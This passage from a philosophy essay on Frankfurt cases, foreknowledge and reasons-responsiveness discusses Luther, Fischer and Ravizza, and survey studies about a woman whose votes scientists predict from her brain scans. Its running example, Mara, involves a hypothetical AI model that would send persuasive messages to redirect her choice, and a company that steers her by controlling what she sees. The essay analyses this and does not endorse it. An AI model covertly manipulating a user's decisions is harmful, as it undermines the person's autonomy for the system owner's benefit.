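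It is harder to say whether Joe's first step is itself a robust alternative. Widerker and Goetz describe a version in which Black would act if the agent thought about Vienna. Nobody would blame the agent for failing to think about Vienna, even though doing so would have spared him blame. Supporters of buffered cases say that Joe's position is similar, since he doesn't know that paying attention would make Black intervene and so relieve him of blame.

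But Joe ought to pay attention to moral reasons anyway. Lockie, building on work by Carlos Moya, argues that a person who does everything they can to reach the right decision, until something blocks them, is not responsible for failing to reach it. Joe could have made that effort and didn't. He can know that he is avoiding an uncomfortable thought without knowing about Black. This may explain why we blame him, and if so, his responsibility still depends on having an alternative. Hunt's Jones is a better case for Frankfurt's side if sparing Smith never occurs to him, but then some people will wonder how he could have been expected to consider it.

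### Two senses of "undetermined"

Kane argued that no controller could solve Black's problem without assuming determinism. If Jones's choice is undetermined right up to the moment he makes it, Black can't know the choice until it is too late to intervene. If Black acts earlier, then Black is responsible. Cain (2014), in *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples*, replies that "undetermined up to the moment it occurs" can mean two things:

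- At *each* earlier moment, what had happened by then did not guarantee the choice.
- *All* the earlier moments taken together do not guarantee the choice.

An event can be undetermined in the first sense but not in the second. Cain imagines an atom that moves at random but never jumps, so its position at any moment is the limit of its positions just before. A controller wants it to be at point P at noon. The rule is that when less than 1/*n* of a second remains, the atom must be within 1/*n* of a metre of P. In the last tenth of a second, it must be within 10 centimetres, and in the last hundredth, within one centimetre. The controller takes over if the atom ever breaks the rule.

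Suppose the atom never strays beyond the allowed distance from P, so the controller never pushes it back. At every moment before noon, the atom could still have strayed, so nothing had yet settled where it would be at noon. But the allowed distance shrinks towards zero as noon approaches, and because the atom can't jump, it must be at P at noon. If it had strayed, the controller would still have had time to push it back. The controller therefore guarantees the result without touching the atom or relying on determinism.

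Incompatibilists normally require only that a free choice be undetermined in the first sense. The second sense would rule out even this atom's wildly random movements. So Kane has not proved that every example with a sign must fail. Cain says Widerker's version of the dilemma is safer because it concerns a sign at a fixed time, such as a blush at noon. For the same reason, it doesn't cover cases like Joe's, in which Black might have to act at any time before the decision.

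Cain's point is logically correct, but it gives Black little practical help. It requires a controller that can act in any remaining time, however short. A real machine needs some minimum time to act, perhaps a tenth of a second, and can do nothing about a change that comes when less time is left. It has to rely on the information it has at the last moment it can still act, so Widerker's dilemma applies to it. Nor is it clear that a decision approaches its outcome smoothly, as the atom approaches P. Cain, who has other objections to Frankfurt's examples, claims only to have weakened this objection.

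### A foreknower who does nothing

Hunt's more radical proposal removes the intervener. Suppose God infallibly believed yesterday that Jones would decide to kill Smith. If Pike's argument is right, Jones can't refrain from doing what God believed he would do, so he has no alternative. But God's belief does not cause Jones's decision. Jones thinks and acts just as he would have if nobody had known what he would do. Hunt concludes that Jones is responsible, and that the foreknowledge takes away his alternatives but not his freedom.

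The belief guarantees the decision, as a perfect sign would, but nothing has to causally determine it. Fischer (1995) defends Frankfurt's examples in a related way in *Libertarianism and Avoid Ability*. He says Widerker's criticism assumes that Molina was wrong about middle knowledge. If Black had such knowledge of what Jones would freely do, he wouldn't need a blush as a sign.

Hunt's example persuades only people who already think that infallible foreknowledge removes alternatives, which Ockham's followers deny. Even those who accept Pike's reasoning may conclude that Jones isn't responsible, as fatalists usually do.

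Vihvelin, a compatibilist, argues that Black doesn't remove Jones's alternatives either. Suppose you bet on tails in an evening coin toss, and your opponent has a friend called Black whose predictions are always right. Each morning, Black predicts how the coin will land. If he predicts tails, he fixes the coin so that it lands heads. One morning he predicts heads, does nothing and goes to sleep. The coin lands heads, and you lose.

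Vihvelin says that you lost this toss fairly, because nobody tampered with the coin and it had a 50 percent chance of landing tails. With Black around, the coin never *will* land tails, but it doesn't follow that it never *can*. In the same way, when Black leaves Jones alone, Jones can choose otherwise, though he doesn't.

This seems right if Black merely happens never to make a mistake. If he *could not* make one, Pike's argument would apply to his predictions as it does to God's beliefs.

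### A machine that is right 95 percent of the time

Frankfurt says that a machine could replace Black. Suppose it reads a brain signal shortly before each of 1,000 people chooses how to vote, and it intervenes whenever the signal indicates a vote for the rival of Black's candidate. Without any intervention, 800 of them would vote for Black's candidate and 200 for the rival. Suppose also that the machine predicts 95 percent of each group correctly, making it much more accurate than the brain scans that forecast button presses, and that its interventions always work.

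| How the person would vote if left alone | What the machine forecasts | What the machine does | How the person votes | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's candidate | Black's candidate | Nothing | Black's candidate | 760 |
| Black's candidate | The rival | Intervenes | Black's candidate | 40 |
| The rival | The rival | Intervenes | Black's candidate | 190 |
| The rival | Black's candidate | Nothing | The rival | 10 |

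Jones is one of the 760 people who voted for Black's candidate as the machine had forecast. Because of that forecast, the machine did nothing. It made the same forecast about ten people who voted for the rival, 1.3 percent of the 770 it left alone. The forecast therefore doesn't guarantee the vote. If Jones had turned to the rival after the machine read his signal, the machine would not have stopped him.

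The 1.3 percent error rate doesn't establish that Jones himself had a 1.3 percent chance of voting for the rival, because earlier causes may already have fixed his vote. The idle machine didn't take away his alternative in either case, since either those causes had already removed it or he still had it.

The machine restricts the group as a whole. Without it, 200 people would have voted for the rival, and with it only ten do. So before the machine reads his signal, Jones has a much smaller chance of voting for the rival than he would have without the machine. That limits what he can achieve, even though it plays no part in how he votes.

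In the other 40 mistakes, the machine makes people vote as they would have voted anyway. They vote the same way as Jones, but the machine causes their votes, so they don't deserve the credit or blame that he does. An intervener who relies on a fallible sign will sometimes act when there is no need.

Black could set the machine to intervene on weaker evidence. Suppose it then catches 198 of the 200 people who favour the rival, but also overrides 160 of the 800 who don't, four times as many unnecessary interventions as before. If the signal is poor enough, Black can be certain of catching everyone who favours the rival only by overriding all the voters, and then nobody votes on their own. Frankfurt's Black wants always to get his way and never to act unnecessarily, but with a fallible sign he usually has to give up some of one aim to get more of the other.

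Overall accuracy can also mislead. A machine that overrode all 200 supporters of the rival and 50 of the other 800 people would again be right 95 percent of the time, but nobody would get to vote for the rival. The buffered cases work the same way. Many people who think about their moral reasons would still cheat on their taxes, so Black would often intervene needlessly, but nobody could decide to pay without first triggering his intervention. If nobody *could* vote for the rival without giving the signal, the only alternative open to the 750 people left alone would be to give it.

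In the redirection version of Mara's example, if the assistant wrongly forecasts a yes, it sends no messages and she can simply refuse. Even if it did send them, they might fail to persuade her, whereas Frankfurt's Black has a method that can't fail. So the example does not show that Mara was unable to refuse. (Whether it is bad for her that the system holds this power in reserve is a separate question, about domination.)

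### What survives for each side

Defenders of the principle can say that, after more than fifty years, nobody has produced an example that clearly removes every relevant alternative and clearly leaves the person responsible. Lockie thinks the principle is close to self-evident, so only a very convincing example could overturn it. Fischer discusses a similar challenge, developed in conversation with Patrick Todd, which says that the arguments are so intricate and so close that it seems unwise to give up such a plausible principle because of them. He reports that some journals have stopped accepting papers on the subject.

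He replies that he doesn't rest his case on any one example. His general view, that responsibility depends on how an act actually came about, fits our reactions to many cases. It also explains why the principle seemed true. In ordinary life, people who act freely can nearly always do otherwise, so it is easy to confuse acting freely with being able to do otherwise.

Widerker, an important opponent of Frankfurt who helped to develop the dilemma, decided in 2006 that a version of Frankfurt's argument works. In his example, Jones has promised to visit his uncle in hospital before an operation, but on the way he meets Mary, a former girlfriend, who is in town for a few hours. While he is deliberating, a change in his brain makes it impossible for him to decide to keep his promise. He doesn't notice the change, it doesn't affect his deliberation, and he decides on his own to spend the afternoon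 with Mary. Lockie objects that Jones could still have deliberated his way towards visiting his uncle until the change in his brain stopped him, and that in that case he would have been excused.

Widerker is still an incompatibilist. He now thinks an undetermined decision can be blameworthy even when the person had no alternative. So even a successful Frankfurt example would not establish compatibilism, because determinism might threaten responsibility in another way.

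Vihvelin thinks Jones keeps his alternatives, and Frankfurt thinks he loses them. But both hold Jones responsible, and neither thinks Black's forecast excuses him.

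## Luther at Worms: being predictable because of one's own reasons

In April 1521, at an assembly in Worms, officials of the Holy Roman Empire told Martin Luther to take back his writings against the Church. He asked for a day to think about it, then refused, reportedly saying, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Anyone who knew him well could probably have predicted this. But nobody stood ready to force him to refuse, as Black stood ready to force Jones, and the most powerful people in the room wanted him to give in. If he really could not recant, his own convictions prevented it.

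In *Four Views on Free Will*, by Fischer, Kane and colleagues, Robert Kane retells an argument about Luther from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 book *Elbow Room*. Dennett asks us to suppose that Luther's words were literally true, so that given his character and motives he could not have recanted at that moment. Dennett thinks this would not excuse Luther, who was taking full responsibility for his refusal. He concludes that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. According to *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity*, people don't regard this kind of inability as a defect, and it even seems to give the decision extra weight.

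### What friends can foresee

John Stuart Mill believed that anyone who knew a person's character and motives completely could predict their conduct as surely as a physical event, but he did not think this threatened freedom. In *A System of Logic*, he points out that people don't feel less free when their close friends are sure what they will do, and are more likely to resent a friend's doubt. For example, if a man leaves a friend alone with his wallet and counts the notes when he gets back, she will be hurt that he wasn't sure she would be honest.

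This is evidence about how being predicted feels, mainly when the prediction is flattering and comes from someone we trust. Few people enjoy hearing "I knew you'd forget," and Mara might dislike learning that a company was sure of her answer. But the wallet example shows that people sometimes want to be predictable, when the prediction is based on what they care about.

### What a person can't bring themselves to do

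Frankfurt, who invented Jones and Black, later wrote about people who can't act against what they care about. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) discusses David Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt accepts that this preference involves no mistake in logic, but says anyone who had it would be crazy. Something would also be wrong with a person who carefully weighed the two and decided to spare the world. For most people, destroying the world to avoid a scratch is unthinkable, meaning they could not bring themselves to do it even if they had the power and skill.

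Frankfurt calls such limits volitional necessities, meaning necessities of the will, and traces them to things a person can't help caring about. They can even leave someone unable to do what they have decided is right.

Like Luther, an addict may be unable to do otherwise, so Frankfurt needs to explain how the two differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his contrast between two addicts with the same irresistible craving. One wishes the craving did not move her, while the other is glad that it does. Frankfurt thinks that only the second takes the drug of her own free will, because she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. Luther refused freely by this test, since he wanted to act on his convictions. Frankfurt adds that it makes no difference whether earlier causes determined the act. A forecast should make no difference either, because it doesn't turn people against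 the desires that move them.

Etye Steinberg explains such cases differently in *Unthinkable actions*, arguing that an action is unthinkable for a person if she judges that she should never treat anything as a reason for doing it. People sometimes act against their judgements, so on this account Luther may have been able to recant, though he was very unlikely to. Both accounts explain why he was easy to predict.

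Frankfurt's test has a well-known weakness. If the drug itself made the second addict glad of her craving, she would still pass the test, but many people would doubt that she takes the drug freely. One reply is to ask whether the process behind her choice could have responded to reasons for stopping.

### Fischer and Ravizza's theory

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of this kind in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They distinguish two kinds of control. In one of Fischer's examples, Sally turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go any other way, her instructor would have turned the car right. Sally lacks *regulative control*, which is control over whether the car goes right or left, but she has *guidance control* because she steers it to the right herself.

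In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) argues that responsibility requires only guidance control, so he can leave open whether determinism or God's foreknowledge takes away a person's alternatives. A person has guidance control over an act if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons to the right degree. Fischer and Ravizza use "mechanism" to mean the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge.

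To test whether the mechanism responds to reasons, we keep it the same, imagine that the person had different reasons, and ask what the person would have done. Responding to reasons has two parts. *Receptivity* is recognising that something is a reason, and *reactivity* is acting on the reasons one recognises.

It is hard to decide how responsive the mechanism has to be. If it had to act on every sufficient reason, nobody would be responsible for weakness of will, such as having a third drink while knowing that two were enough. If it had to respond to only one reason, the test would be too easy to pass. Suppose Mara would refuse the assistant if it charged 3 percent a year but accept it at 5 or 8 percent. She responds to one reason for refusing, but she doesn't seem to understand what a fee is. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains how Fischer and Ravizza dealt with this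 "problem of strange patterns" by requiring more receptivity than reactivity. The reasons the mechanism would recognise must form an understandable pattern and include some moral ones, but it need only act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one possible situation.

Alfred Mele objected to this low standard for reactivity with the case of Fred, whose fear of going outside has kept him at home for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so his mechanism meets the standard. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home, but add that he may not deserve blame, since only something as drastic as a fire would have moved him. They hold that "reactivity is all of a piece", so a mechanism that can act on one sufficient reason can act on others. This is hard to believe about phobias,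 since Fred's ability to leave during a fire hardly shows that he could have left for the wedding. Mara's case doesn't depend on this dispute, because ordinary reasons would have changed her answer.

The theory also requires that the mechanism be the person's own. Children gradually learn that their choices affect the world and that others can fairly praise or blame them for those choices. By coming to see themselves this way, they take responsibility for the mechanisms that produce their actions. If a surgeon secretly rewired someone's brain last night, the new mechanism might respond well to reasons, but the person would not have taken responsibility for it.

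Michael Bratman doubts that this history is always necessary. He suggests that the surgeon may have done something terrible and still have produced a responsible person. Fischer and Ravizza answer by comparing two drivers who are equally unable to respond to reasons, one because he drank too much and the other because somebody drugged him. They argue that history matters because we blame only the first. Bratman replies that it may matter only when someone can't respond to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza admit that the example does not settle the question, though they would find it odd if history mattered in one kind of case and not the other.

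Mele raised another problem with Phil, who comes home from London convinced that determinism is true and that responsibility is only a useful myth. Phil no longer sees himself as responsible, so on this theory he isn't. Fischer and Ravizza compare him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken. But Phil can still control what he does. If he broke a promise, most people would resent it, and learning about his philosophy probably wouldn't lessen their resentment.

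### Testing Mara's yes

Suppose the assistant charges Mara 0.5 percent a year and she can cancel whenever she likes. Here is how she would respond if something about the offer or her circumstances were different:

| Change | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fee is 3 percent | No | That is more than her own mistakes cost her |
| She can't cancel for five years | No | She wants to be able to change her mind |
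| The assistant buys only its owner's funds | No | She doubts that it would choose the best ones |
| A friend lost money by using it | No | It may not be as good as it looks |
| She has started to enjoy managing her savings | No | She no longer wants the help |
| The fee is 0.6 percent | Yes | The difference is too small to matter |

These answers form an understandable pattern, so Mara's decision process is receptive to reasons. It is also reactive to reasons, because she would act on several of them. If she has been making decisions about money this way for years, the process is also her own.

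All six answers are the same in the foreseen version as in the watched version, because the silent forecast affects neither the offer nor what she knows or thinks about it. She would still have refused at a fee of 3 percent. The program could forecast her answers well across a range of offers only if its forecasts depended on the same reasons as her answers.

In the redirection version, if the fee had been 3 percent, the system would have sent its messages, which might have persuaded her. Some of the answers in the table could then change from no to yes. If the messages always worked, she would end up agreeing whatever the fee was.

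### Is the system on standby part of the mechanism?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with the musician Frank Zappa playing the banjo. If Jimi Hendrix asked him to play the guitar instead, Zappa would gladly switch, except that a demon called Jerry Garcia would make him keep playing the banjo. With the demon there, Zappa can't respond to Hendrix's request. Fischer and Ravizza therefore leave the demon out when they test the mechanism, because the demon did nothing to produce the banjo playing. For the same reason, they would leave out the messages that the assistant never sent to Mara.

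This seems reasonable, but it depends on where the mechanism begins and ends. Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for deciding this, and assume that each act has a natural candidate. How we describe the mechanism can determine the result. If the mechanism is Mara together with the standby system, and the messages always work, no change in the fee would make any difference. If it is "thinking about a fee of 0.5 percent", we can't test it with a different fee at all. Critics may suspect that the theory's defenders pick whichever description gives the answer they want.

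Leaving out everything that did nothing can't be the whole rule either. Suppose Luther was never tempted to recant, but his conscience would have stopped him if he had been. His conscience did no more that day than Black did, yet nobody would leave it out when asking what kind of process produced his refusal. The difference seems to be that the conscience is his, which suggests that we need the idea of ownership even to decide what belongs to the mechanism.

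If so, the answer may depend partly on Mara. If she had set up the messages herself, because she knew she would lose her nerve and wanted a program to talk her round, there would be a good case for counting them as part of how she makes decisions. The case is much weaker if a company that wants her business installed them without telling her.

### Testing the person instead

Some philosophers apply the test to the person rather than to a mechanism. Kadri Vihvelin treats the ability to choose otherwise as a bundle of dispositions, tendencies like the fragility of a glass. To find out whether Mara could have refused, we hold fixed whatever in her underlies those dispositions and look at situations where nothing interferes with it. In many of them she refuses, so she had the ability. The same is true of Jones, which is why Vihvelin thinks Black leaves him able to choose otherwise.

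Fischer also sets interference aside, but only to describe how Jones actually decided. He denies that doing so gives Jones an alternative. A pianist whose piano is in a locked house still has the ability to play in one sense, but she can't play tonight. Vihvelin's test clearly shows that Jones has an ability like the pianist's, but they disagree about whether that is enough to give him an alternative.

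Michael McKenna asks whether the whole person is responsive to reasons, as Vihvelin does, but agrees with Fischer that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. He avoids the problem of where a mechanism ends, but he has to explain how Jones can be responsive to reasons when Black would have blocked any other choice. He answers by appealing to the dispositions at work in what Jones actually did.

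Fischer holds that responsibility depends on how an act actually came about. Carolina Sartorio asks why it should then also depend on such dispositions, that is, on what the person would have done in other situations. She imagines two men who each shoot an enemy out of revenge. Frank would have held his fire if he had learned that his victim had five children to support, but Insensitive Frank would not have. Fischer's theory seems to imply that only Frank acted freely, although both men appear to have shot for the same reasons and in the same way.

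Sartorio's solution is to count absences of reasons among the causes of an act. Frank fired partly because his victim had no such children, while their absence played no part in Insensitive Frank's decision. In the same way, Mara agreed partly because the fee was not 3 percent and because no friend of hers had lost money. On this view, the first five rows of the table describe part of what caused her to agree. The silent forecast did not cause her to agree, since she would have done so with or without it.

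*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) objects that Sartorio's answer counts far too many things as causes. If a man spends the weekend at home because there are no good films on, then he is also at home because no violent intruders have driven him out. The paper keeps the usual account and defends it with the philosopher David Lewis's idea that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Saying that Frank was responsive to reasons tells us something about the process that led him to shoot. This seems a better answer than Sartorio's because it doesn't require us to count the absence of every possible intruder as a cause.

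### Easier to forecast and easier to steer

People who respond reliably to reasons are easy to predict and to steer if one knows their reasons. If the company knows that Mara will accept any fee below 1 percent, it can charge her 0.99 percent while charging other customers half as much. If it knows that she is most unhappy with her savings after the market falls, it can wait for a fall and then remind her, truthfully, of her past mistakes.

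In both cases Mara decides for her own reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory would probably count her as responsible. They say that someone whose brain another person directly manipulates is like a marionette. Mara is nothing like that, but the company still has a lot of influence over what she does. So we can't use a theory of whether she controls her choice to judge how much power other people have over it.

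Being less responsive to reasons would not help Mara. If she agreed or refused at random, she would be harder to steer but would also accept more bad offers. Her responsiveness gives her some protection, because a company that wants her to agree has to offer something she thinks is worth having. The protection is weakest against a company that chooses which reasons reach her. However good she is at recognising reasons, she can't respond to a competitor's lower fee if she never hears of it. To control her answer without lying to her, the company would mostly need to control what she sees.

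### Is it a loss to be unable to do wrong?

Susan Wolf argued in her 1990 book *Freedom within Reason* that praise and blame have different requirements. To deserve blame, a person must have been able to do the right thing. But someone can deserve praise even if she was psychologically unable to do anything else. A woman who sees a child drowning and can't bring herself to walk past deserves credit for saving the child. Wolf asks how the ability to act against good reasons could make the woman any freer.

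Wolf's view awkwardly makes Luther's responsibility depend partly on whether he was right. If he was right, his inability to recant doesn't reduce the credit he deserves. If he was wrong and couldn't see it or act otherwise, Wolf would not blame him. A Lutheran and a Catholic could therefore agree about everything that went on in his mind and still disagree about whether he was responsible.

Determinism also poses a problem for Wolf's view that blame requires the ability to do otherwise, because incompatibilists say determinism removes that ability. Wolf replies that even if physics fixes every movement of a person's body, their psychology might still leave more than one choice open.

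Kane objects that this ignores where a person's character came from. He allows that Luther may have been responsible for refusing to recant even if he could not have done otherwise that day. But Kane argues that, to be responsible, Luther must have helped form his own character through earlier choices that nothing determined, which Kane calls "self-forming actions". He thinks Luther plausibly made such choices during his years of inner struggle before Worms. Without them, Kane argues, Luther could never have done anything to make himself different.

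Aristotle also thought that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them. Frankfurt thinks this is a mistake. To him, it matters whether a person now accepts their motives as their own, not how they came to have them. Mill took a middle position. He thought people can change their characters if they want to, though earlier experience gives them that wish. Kane would reply that if earlier causes determined the wish, the person still isn't the ultimate source of what they become.

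Manipulation is a problem for Frankfurt here and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, for Wolf's and Fischer's theories as well. If someone had secretly implanted Luther's convictions the night before, he might have embraced them just as firmly and defended them just as well, but few people would give him the same credit. Incompatibilists ask why an upbringing that determined his convictions would be any better. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that a person normally takes responsibility for how they decide over many years, but an incompatibilist will say that the same causes determined that process too.

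Even Kane's view doesn't imply that accurate forecasts make people less free. He thinks people often act from a character they have already formed, and a friend could forecast those acts very well. Only the self-forming choices have to be undetermined, and people may face those mostly when they are torn between two options. Mara's dislike of managing her savings might go back to such a choice, or just to years of doing it badly. But suppose the company now offering to help also ran her savings website, and deliberately made it so confusing that she came to hate using it. Her agreement would still depend on all the reasons in the table, and it would be even easier to forecast, because the company had created one of her main reasons for agreeing.

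## Jill and the brain scanner: what people say about predicted choices

Mill thought that people don't feel less free when their friends can tell what they will do. Philosophers have since tested claims like this with surveys. One reason for doing so is that philosophers judge theories of free will partly by how well they fit everyday intuitions, as Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis explain in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*.

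In 2005 and 2006, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues published studies in which people imagined a supercomputer that can deduce the future from the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. Twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, it predicts that he will rob a bank at 6 pm on a particular day in 2195, and he does. *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, 2020) reports that 76 percent of the people surveyed in the original studies said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83 percent said he was morally responsible. The answers were similar when Jeremy saved a child from a fire or went jogging.

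The supercomputer is a modern version of Laplace's intelligence, so the story combines determinism with prediction. A later story concentrates on prediction.

### Jill's month in the scanner

*It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) describes a woman called Jill, who agrees to wear a lightweight brain scanner for a month as part of an experiment. Neuroscientists use her brain activity to predict every decision she makes before she is aware of making it, and they are right 100 percent of the time. They can't alter her brain activity. On election day they see that she is about to vote for Smith for president and Green for governor, and she does. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too.

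Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, gave this story to 147 students at Georgia State University and analysed the answers of the 122 who passed their attention and comprehension checks. Of these, 91 percent agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 90.2 percent agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12.3 percent agreed that, if the technology existed, people would have no free will, and only 11.5 percent agreed that people would not truly deserve blame for bad actions.

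Disbelief in the scanner probably doesn't explain the students' answers, since 80 percent said that such technology was possible. Most of those who disagreed mentioned the complexity of the brain, the cost, or moral and legal limits, and nobody mentioned souls or free will. The answers also don't seem to depend on a theory of the mind. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter found much the same pattern when they emphasised that the mind is physical, and when they replaced the scientists with mindreaders.

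### When the scientists could also change her vote

In another version, the scientists can change Jill's decisions without her noticing. They change her vote for governor but leave her vote for president alone. Nahmias and Thompson report answers from a separate sample of 166 people. (The percentages can't all come from 166 answers, so the researchers probably excluded some people, as they did in the first sample.)

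| What the scientists could do | Agreed that she voted of her own free will | Agreed that she was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Predict her votes but not alter them | 91% | 90.2% |
| Predict and alter her votes, but they left this one alone | 74.3% | 83.2% |

When the scientists did change Jill's vote, 80.2 percent said that she lacked free will and 74.3 percent said that she lacked responsibility. So people don't call Jill free in every case.

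The second row of the table is the closest match in these studies to the redirection version of Mara's example, in which the assistant could have changed her mind but never needed to. Ratings of free will fell by nearly 17 percentage points, which is a fairly large drop, although Nahmias and Thompson say that the mere possibility of manipulation "slightly lowered" the ratings. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between samples like these, but it could plausibly explain the seven-point drop in responsibility.

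Still, the power to intervene may not explain the whole drop. The second sample read about an untouched vote and an altered one together, and may have suspected that scientists who tampered with one vote had also influenced the other. But the untouched vote may have looked freer beside the altered one, in which case the study understates the effect. These scientists also used their power over Jill, on the same day, whereas Mara's assistant never sent its messages. A cleaner test would randomly assign some people to a story in which the scientists could alter any vote but never did.

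The two drops may also differ because some people use "free will" to cover more than the control that responsibility requires, including freedom from other people's power. At least 8.9 percent of the second sample (83.2 − 74.3) must have agreed that Jill was responsible without agreeing that she voted of her own free will.

### Did people accept the story?

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that people call Jill free only because they change the story in their minds. Readers always fill in some details. In an older study, people heard a story in which God answered two prayers, and they later recalled that God had finished with one before turning to the other, though the story hadn't mentioned any order. The same people said elsewhere that God could do two things at once.

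Rose and colleagues distinguish *importing*, where people add something that a story leaves open, from *intrusion*, where they add something that contradicts it. If people assume that nothing determines human choices in advance, this assumption could intrude on a story about perfect prediction. They would then be judging a Jill whose votes the scientists could predict wrongly.

In their first experiment, they gave the original texts about Jill to 115 American adults online and analysed 102 answers. Among those who read that the scientists only predicted her vote, 94 percent said she chose freely, which confirms the earlier result. But most of them also said she could still have done something else. The third experiment used a simpler story, in which Jill presses a button and scientists predict that she will use her left hand. This time 97 percent said she chose freely.

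| Question | Voting story: share answering yes | Button story: share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| After the brain pattern occurred, could she have chosen differently? | 69% | 24% |
| When she became aware of what she was going to do, could she have chosen differently? | 81% | 51% |
| At that point, could she have changed her mind and chosen differently? | 84% | 62% |

The table includes only people who said Jill chose freely. Rose and colleagues count every yes as intrusion, because they think a perfectly accurate prediction leaves Jill no alternative. In the voting story, 60 percent answered yes to all three questions, even though the text stayed on screen while they answered.

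The second and fourth experiments repeated the two stories with seven-point scales instead of yes-or-no questions and produced the same pattern. Rose and colleagues concluded from a statistical analysis that judging Jill free leads people to think she has alternatives, not the other way round. But the analysis relies on correlations between answers that people gave in the same sitting, so it is weak evidence about which judgement leads to the other.

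In the fifth experiment, people rated their agreement that someone with *exactly the same* brain activity as Jill could still decide to use her right hand. The average was 5.23 out of 7, a little above "somewhat agree". In the sixth, people imagined that the universe was recreated as it was just before Jill's decision and estimated the chance that she would now use her right hand. Of those who read that the scientists only predicted her choice, 69 percent gave a figure between zero and 100. Rose and colleagues classify this as importing, since the story doesn't strictly rule out a different result.

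### What perfect accuracy rules out

A defender of the original studies can reply that many of these answers don't contradict the story. The scientists can be right every time about what Jill *will* do even if she *could* do something else, just as Smith was right about Jones's trip to the beach. Nahmias and Thompson say their story suggests that earlier brain activity is sufficient for each decision, but admit that it doesn't explicitly describe determinism.

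People who read the voting story also learn that Jill sometimes changes her mind at the last second and that the scientists foresee it. So someone who says that Jill could have changed her mind about Green may just mean that she could have made another last-second change, with a different brain pattern and a different prediction.

People's answers about the altered vote support this reply. Of those who said that Jill was not free when the scientists changed her vote, only 12 percent said that she could have voted differently after the brain pattern occurred, compared with 69 percent in the table. In each story a brain pattern leads to a vote, but in one of them the scientists produced the pattern. People seem to take "could have voted differently" to mean that nobody stopped Jill from choosing differently, which is how they often use "could" in everyday life.

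The button story is the best evidence for the reply. Nearly everyone called Jill free, but only 24 percent of those people said that she could have switched hands after the brain pattern. Their answers to the other two questions help the defender less. 51 percent answered yes to one, 62 percent to the other, and 49 percent to both, so 64 percent (51 + 62 − 49) answered yes to at least one and 36 percent answered no to both. Some people must have thought that Jill couldn't switch after the pattern but could switch later, when she became aware of her decision. They may have been confused, or thought that a change of mind would bring a new pattern with it.

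The fifth experiment is harder to dismiss, because its question specifies that the brain activity is the same. Many people seem to believe that two people in the same brain state could choose differently, which makes responses to Jill's case poor evidence that ordinary people are compatibilists. But they might still call her free if they gave up that belief.

### The supercomputer again

Nadelhoffer, one of Nahmias's co-authors in 2005 and 2006, used the supercomputer scenario again in a 2020 study with Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols. The study had 1,296 participants, all in the United States. Some read about the supercomputer, and others read about a universe that restarts repeatedly and unfolds in exactly the same way each time. In some versions, a robot took Jeremy's place.

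The participants also estimated the chance that Jeremy would do something other than what the computer had predicted, or the equivalent for the repeating universe. Half of those who read about a particular person or robot gave a chance above zero. Among those who read about a human and gave a chance of zero, only 39 percent said that he acted freely, compared with 76 percent in the original study.

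These figures may overstate the problem. The researchers counted anyone who moved a slider off zero as having misread the story, but the label at zero was only "very unlikely". Also, people who say there is no chance that Jeremy would do otherwise may be imagining that he would rob the bank no matter what he wanted, which is not what determinism means.

Compatibilists can also reply that people who say Jeremy could have done otherwise mean only that he would have if something earlier had been different. In a 2004 survey by Nahmias and his colleagues, people thought of a hard decision they had made and explained what they meant by "I could have chosen otherwise". Sixty-two percent meant that they could have done so only if something had been different, and 35 percent meant that they could have even if everything had been the same.

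Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues reply that this reading doesn't fit a question about chances well. If "a chance that Jeremy does something else" means only that he would have done so with a different past, there is nearly always such a chance, for robots as well as people. But their participants gave robots lower chances than people, which is a good reason to think that many participants had real indeterminism in mind, at least for human beings.

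An earlier survey found less evidence that people treat human choices as special. In Nahmias (2006), *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, 99 students were asked whether three events would happen again each time the universe was recreated from the same starting point. Of these, 49 thought that a lightning strike might not happen again, 52 thought the same about a woman's choice of ice cream, and 55 about another woman's decision to steal a necklace. Only nine students thought that the lightning would always strike the same tree but that the two women might choose differently. Many of the others seemed to think that anything complicated could turn out differently.

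### The fear of being bypassed

Nahmias suggested that people fear what he calls *bypassing*, rather than determinism itself. Bypassing happens when something produces a person's actions without involving their thoughts, wishes and decisions, as when a doctor taps someone's knee and the leg kicks. If he is right, a perfect forecast shouldn't worry people as long as it works by detecting their reasons.

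The answers about Jill fit this suggestion. Only 15.5 percent agreed that the technology would mean people's reasons had no effect on what they did. The more strongly people agreed with statements like this one, the less inclined they were to believe in free will and responsibility under such technology (the correlation was 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match). In the version where the scientists altered Jill's vote, 59.4 percent said her reasons played no role.

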